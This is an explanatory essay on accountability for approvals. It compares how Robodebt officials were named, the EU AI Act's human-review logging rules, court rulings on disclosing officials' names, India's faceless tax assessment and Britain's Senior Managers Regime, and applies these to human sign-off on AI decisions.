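
People did approve Robodebt as a whole, and records show who approved it and when. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, designed it. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed the memo on 20 February, and his signature allowed officials to develop the idea.

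Officials then prepared a proposal for the cabinet that left out the averaging and stated that no new law was needed. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, as one of 51 budget proposals in the same portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The ministers on that committee had put their names to a proposal that didn't describe the scheme. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" has the same flaw on a smaller scale if it doesn't show what Alice saw.

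In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, investigated the scheme. A deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services misled the investigation, and the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The scheme continued until 2019, when the government's most senior legal adviser found that parts of the averaging were unlawful.

Morrison blames the departments. According to AAP, he said in March 2026 that he had "relied upon, and followed" their advice. The royal commissioner had referred him for investigation over whether he had knowingly let the cabinet be misled, but the anti-corruption commission found he had not acted corruptly. If a minister can approve a scheme based on a misleading description, somebody also has to identify the people who wrote it.

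### Ten officials without names

A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Its main report criticised officials by name. The commissioner put her referrals of individuals to other investigators in a separate chapter and recommended that the government keep it sealed to avoid prejudicing later court cases. Two other bodies then investigated individuals.

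| Publication | Findings about individuals | Whom it named |
|---|---|---|
| Royal commission's main report, 2023 | Criticised officials and ministers | The people it criticised |
| Royal commission's sealed chapter, public since March 2026 | Referred people for investigation | The people it referred |
| Public Service Commission, 2024 | 12 of 16 people had breached the code of conduct | Two former department heads |
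| National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026 | Two of six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct | All six |

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the civil service, counted 97 breaches by 12 people. It named Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of the Department of Human Services, and attributed 25 breaches to them. The other ten accounted for 72, which included misleading ministers and failing to speak up when they had reason to think the scheme was unlawful. Four of the ten still worked in the public service, and the recommended penalties ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions.

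Australian law forbids the commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer at the time, to name someone in this position unless disclosure is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances". He gave four reasons for leaving the ten unnamed:

- Naming could punish people too much. Someone who would have received a reprimand might lose a new job outside government.
- They should have a chance to rebuild their careers and put the matter behind them.
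- The royal commission had already changed how public servants behaved, so the names weren't needed as a deterrent.
- The public service runs several hundred conduct investigations a year. If people feared being named, they might cooperate less and sue more.

De Brouwer thought the former department heads were different because they had far more power and the failures had harmed so many people. He also thought that anyone who read a meaningful account of the findings could have worked out who they were, and that a vaguer account might have led people to suspect the wrong officials.

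In *The APSC's Robodebt code of conduct inquiry*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Andrew Podger, who once held de Brouwer's job, rejected all four reasons. He asked why a new employer shouldn't know about past misconduct and argued that naming people was by far the most effective way to make other public servants take the code seriously.

The evidence from auditors and peer reviewers gives de Brouwer some support on deterrence, since publishing a name the employer already knew usually made little measurable difference. But disclosure did reduce misreporting in the laboratory experiment on auditors, and some of these officials had misled people, so the threat of publicity might have deterred them.

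The argument about proportion is stronger. The commission keeps a record of the breaches, and for five years former officials who want government work must disclose them when asked, so the employer with the most reason to care can find out. If the names were published, an official with one moderate breach would appear in the same headlines as people who had committed many serious ones.

Podger also complained that the commission had published too little of its reasoning, a complaint that applies even to the people it named. The totals alone, 12 breaches for Campbell and 13 for Leon, could make Leon look slightly worse, although she took over after the scheme had been running for two years. The commission found that she had misrepresented the legal position to the Ombudsman and been slow to pass on legal advice. She says that she acted as fast as she could, ordered the scheme to stop when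 ministers delayed, and lost her post two weeks later. Readers need the details of both records to compare them. The commission could also have published a fuller account of the other ten under labels such as "Official A".

### What Australia has published since

The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it. It reversed that decision after its inspector intervened, as Dreyfus explained in *Robodebt Royal Commission Confidential Chapter* when he postponed the chapter's release in 2024. On 11 March 2026 the commission published a report of more than 400 pages with the evidence on all six. It found serious corrupt conduct by the deputy secretary who had misled the Ombudsman and by a general manager who had misled another department while officials drafted the cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell.

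In the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), the official who led the investigation said that publication would let people see how the commission had reached its conclusions. Publication can help the people the commission cleared, because many others already knew or suspected that they were under investigation. But being cleared of corruption doesn't mean that someone did the job well, and the findings that Campbell breached the code still stand.

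Neither of the two officials will face prosecution over these findings. They made important admissions to the commission, but a criminal court can't use them, and the remaining evidence was too weak. Australia got an explanation partly by limiting how prosecutors could use it. American aviation makes a similar trade with pilots. The mother in Melbourne called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

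The government released the sealed chapter the next day. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek had explained that the investigations it might have prejudiced were over. Its release makes the remaining secrecy harder to defend. Some of the 16 people the Australian Public Service Commission investigated were serving officials named in that chapter, according to its *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024). Unless the government blacked out their names, readers can now see who was accused but not who was cleared. In Pearls and Irritations' *Robodebt report is still not the end of the road*, Podger called on the government to have the decision about the ten names reviewed.

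Naming even two people was controversial. De Brouwer told reporters that it was "extremely unusual to name individuals", according to Information Age. Two people made formal complaints about how he had run the inquiry, and one complaint alleged improper disclosure of information. Independent investigators upheld none of the ten allegations. When redacted papers about the first complaint came out in 2025, de Brouwer published a statement confirming that he was its subject, because readers could identify him anyway (Australian Public Service Commission's *Two independent investigations affirm the conduct of the APS Commissioner*).

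### When EU law requires a record of the approver

The EU's AI Act requires a record of the approver's identity in one narrow area, remote biometric identification. This means using a face or another physical trait to find out who someone is, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Police do this when they compare a suspect's picture with a database of faces. Unlocking a phone doesn't count, because the phone only confirms that the user is who they claim to be.

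Under Article 14(5), no one using such a system may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Article 12(3)(d), the system must be able to log who those people were, along with when it was used, which database it searched and what input led to the match.

If these rules had applied in Kentucky, two people would have had to confirm the match before the police arrested anyone. If each reviewer misses one false match in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. But when the software has found a lookalike, both reviewers see the same resemblance, so the figure could be much closer to one in five. The requirement for separate checks at least stops the second reviewer from simply agreeing with the first.

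The people most likely to use these systems may be exempt from the two-person requirement. EU or national lawmakers can remove it for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The Act doesn't make clear whether the log must still identify a single reviewer in those cases. If police run the search after the event, a separate rule forbids them to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on such a match alone.

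Employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months could be too short for someone like the man in Kentucky, because prosecutors didn't drop his charges until the year after his arrest. Regulators can demand the logs, but the Act doesn't give the person whose face was matched a right to know the reviewers' names.

The Act is much less specific about other high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess benefit claims. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. It doesn't require those people to approve each decision, or require the log to record who approved it. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that "Nobody says who exactly the person is." This describes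 the text fairly, though a law that covers both hospitals and recruitment agencies could hardly specify the right job title for each.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier and postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement, employment and credit assessment among the areas affected. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include face searches, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk AI built into products, they will start on 2 August 2028, as Leaseurope reports.

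Companies also lack detailed instructions on how to comply. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the technical standard for logging and human oversight was still a confidential working draft in early 2026.

The Act might not have covered Robodebt. It treats a system that decides whether to reclaim benefits as high-risk, but only if the system counts as AI, and software that merely follows rules written by people generally doesn't. An official who approves a spreadsheet's output can do as much damage as one who approves a language model's, so a public body would be unwise to keep proper records only when AI is involved.

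### When the affected person asks who it was

In case C-579/21, decided in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether people have a right to know the names of employees who looked at their data. An employee of a Finnish bank who was also a customer learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data in late 2013, and he doubted that they had a good reason. After the bank dismissed him, he asked who they were, when they had looked and why.

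The bank explained that it had wanted to check for a conflict of interest, because the man advised a customer who was owed money by someone with the man's surname. But it refused to identify the employees, because their names were their own personal data.

The court held that EU data protection law entitled the man to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights under that law effectively. Even then, the bank would have to take the employees' rights into account.

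This reasoning favours keeping an approver's name confidential if they followed the employer's procedure. The employer is responsible for the decision and must explain it. The case for disclosure is stronger if there are signs that the approver ignored instructions or had a personal motive, but the affected person may struggle to find such signs without knowing who the approver was. The man in Finland wanted names partly to check the bank's explanation.

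The judgment concerned people who looked at data, not people who made a decision about him. It also dealt with only one source of rights, so a national law on court evidence or official decisions may entitle someone to more. The AI Act will also give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but the explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, much as the Digital Services Act gives users reasons without the moderator's name.

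Some laws don't require an official to be named when software produces a decision. In Germany, a written decision by a public authority must normally carry the signature or name of the authority's head, a deputy or another representative, but the same law waives this for decisions produced with automatic equipment. The exemption makes sense for a parking fine that nobody reviewed. But if an official did review the software's finding, leaving the name off the letter can hide the fact that someone could explain it.

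### When the government wants to hide it

English judges were more sceptical of secrecy in IAB, the asylum housing case. Ministers argued that the names they had blacked out were irrelevant to the legal challenge. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2024, partly because public bodies must be candid with the court when someone challenges their decisions.

Under the ruling, a department can still redact a name if it can justify doing so for a specific reason, such as a threat to someone's safety or to national security. An official's junior grade is not enough by itself. The court thought that if Parliament wanted civil servants to have a general right to anonymity in litigation, it should pass a law.

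The safety exception resembles the one for auditors who face a serious threat, since somebody has to give a reason for hiding a particular name. Doing this for every junior official in a thousand emails would be much more work for a department than blacking out all their names, which is presumably part of why ministers preferred the blanket rule. But having to give a reason also makes someone consider whether each name is really dangerous to reveal.

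The people bringing the case can generally use these documents, including any names in them, only for that case, until someone reads them out or refers to them at a public hearing. The ruling therefore mainly discloses names to the court and the affected person, though there is a risk that they will spread further. By contrast, anything the government releases to one person under a freedom of information request is effectively public, and departments often withhold junior officials' names.

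Australia's law on conduct investigations keeps names secret unless the commissioner can justify disclosing them, while the English ruling requires disclosure unless the department can justify each redaction. The difference is partly sensible, because a finding of misconduct marks someone as guilty and an email in a court file doesn't. An organisation that logs AI approvals could use both approaches, giving a court the full log when someone challenges a decision and keeping internal disciplinary findings confidential unless they concern its leaders.

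### India's unseen tax officers

In 2020, India introduced "faceless" tax assessment, in which taxpayers don't know which officer examines their return and normally never meet them. The government hoped this would stop taxpayers from bribing or pressuring officers, and officers from demanding money.

An automated system assigns the case to a team that may be anywhere in the country. The taxpayer corresponds only with a national centre, which passes messages between the taxpayer and the team. Other teams can verify facts, give technical advice or review a draft decision. Some cases, such as those involving international taxation, stay with ordinary tax officers.

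The department can identify the officer, but the taxpayer cannot. Since 2019 the department has also put a computer-generated number on its letters, so that a taxpayer can check that a letter is genuine and the department can find the file behind it. Actions are much easier to trace under this system than under a shared login.

High courts set aside many early faceless assessments because officers had refused a hearing, ignored the taxpayer's reply or allowed too little time to reply. In 2022 Parliament changed the law so that a taxpayer who asks for a hearing must get one by video. The same law removed a provision that had made assessments void if officials didn't follow the faceless procedure. Anonymity made small misunderstandings harder to fix, because a taxpayer couldn't ring the officer and ask which document was missing, but it didn't cause all of these problems.

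It is much harder to tell whether bribery fell, since neither side reports a successful bribe. Counting complaints wouldn't settle it either, because a taxpayer who doesn't know the officer's name can't name the officer in a complaint. The design hides the officer from the taxpayer, but the officer still knows who the taxpayer is. In February 2025 India's Central Bureau of Investigation opened a case against tax officials and accountants whom it suspected of using inside information to contact taxpayers and offer favourable treatment for money.

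Random assignment may be the most useful part of the design for AI approvals. If an AI system proposes to pay a supplier, the supplier can't easily bribe an approver whom software picks at random from a large pool. The organisation could still reveal the approver's name after the decision, when a bribe can no longer change the outcome. This would expose the approver to revenge, but it would let the affected person question them.

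### Britain's named executives

The UK took the opposite approach with its banks. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary inquiry complained that top bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming not to know what their staff were doing. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms, makes this harder.

A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must give the regulator a written statement of that person's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator must prove that the manager didn't take those steps. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had, but dropped the idea before the regime began. As with command responsibility in the armed forces, the authorities can penalize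 someone who took no part in the decision that went wrong.

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed, and many people couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier running the new system was ready. He had relied too readily on the supplier's assurances, much as someone might approve an AI system's output because it is worded confidently.

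The regulator judged how he had reached his view as well as whether the system failed, so the regime is close to the process accountability that did best in experiments. It also puts pressure on someone who can change the conditions of the work. The approver in the earlier model could not change how much effort a check took, but an executive can pay for better tools, reduce the number of requests or hire more reviewers.

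There is less evidence that the regime has made firms behave better. About 95% of the firms that the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed for a 2020 evaluation said it had improved individuals' behaviour, but firms have a reason to tell their regulator this. Regulators have penalised few senior managers under the regime, which could mean that the threat of a penalty works or that managers seldom face that threat.

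Naming an executive also doesn't remove the need for a record of individual approvals. The executive needs a log of which reviewer approved what to find out whether reviewers are rubber-stamping. If the executive responds to the pressure by threatening reviewers, they will be as frightened as they were before, and the executive will be frightened too. The executive should have to show the regulator how much time reviewers had and how often someone tested their decisions, so that the executive can't easily escape responsibility by blaming a reviewer.

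### Overseers as liability sponges

Some financial regulators now doubt that a human approver is the right safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, suggested in 2026 that retaining firms' overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop. Their doubt fits the evidence from Cigna and from programmers who repeatedly click "allow".

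But overall accountability comes after the damage. A fine for a bank's executive wouldn't have kept the man in Kentucky out of jail, but a reviewer with ten minutes and a second piece of evidence might have. For rare decisions that do severe and immediate harm to one person, it makes sense to require an individual's approval as well.

British parliamentarians have focused on what reviewers are able to do. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote that "the mere presence" of a human in the loop was not enough, and that reviewers must have the information and independence to reach their own view. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that they need permission to disagree and enough time to do it. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green argued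 that many of these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they can't do reliably.

Critics call an overseer in that position a "liability sponge", someone whose main function is to take the blame. The idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone but puts more emphasis on law and money. A company may keep a reviewer it knows is ineffective because, when something goes wrong, it can point out that a trained person signed. Recording the reviewer's name shifts more of the blame onto them unless the company also has to record what it gave them to work with.

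Article 26(2) of the AI Act could help with this, because it requires the organisation to assign reviewers who have the training, authority and support to overrule the system. An employer that doesn't do so has broken the law itself, whoever's name is in the log. From December 2027, companies that break this rule could face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms. A reviewer accused of carelessness could use the employer's staffing records to show that nobody could have done the job properly.
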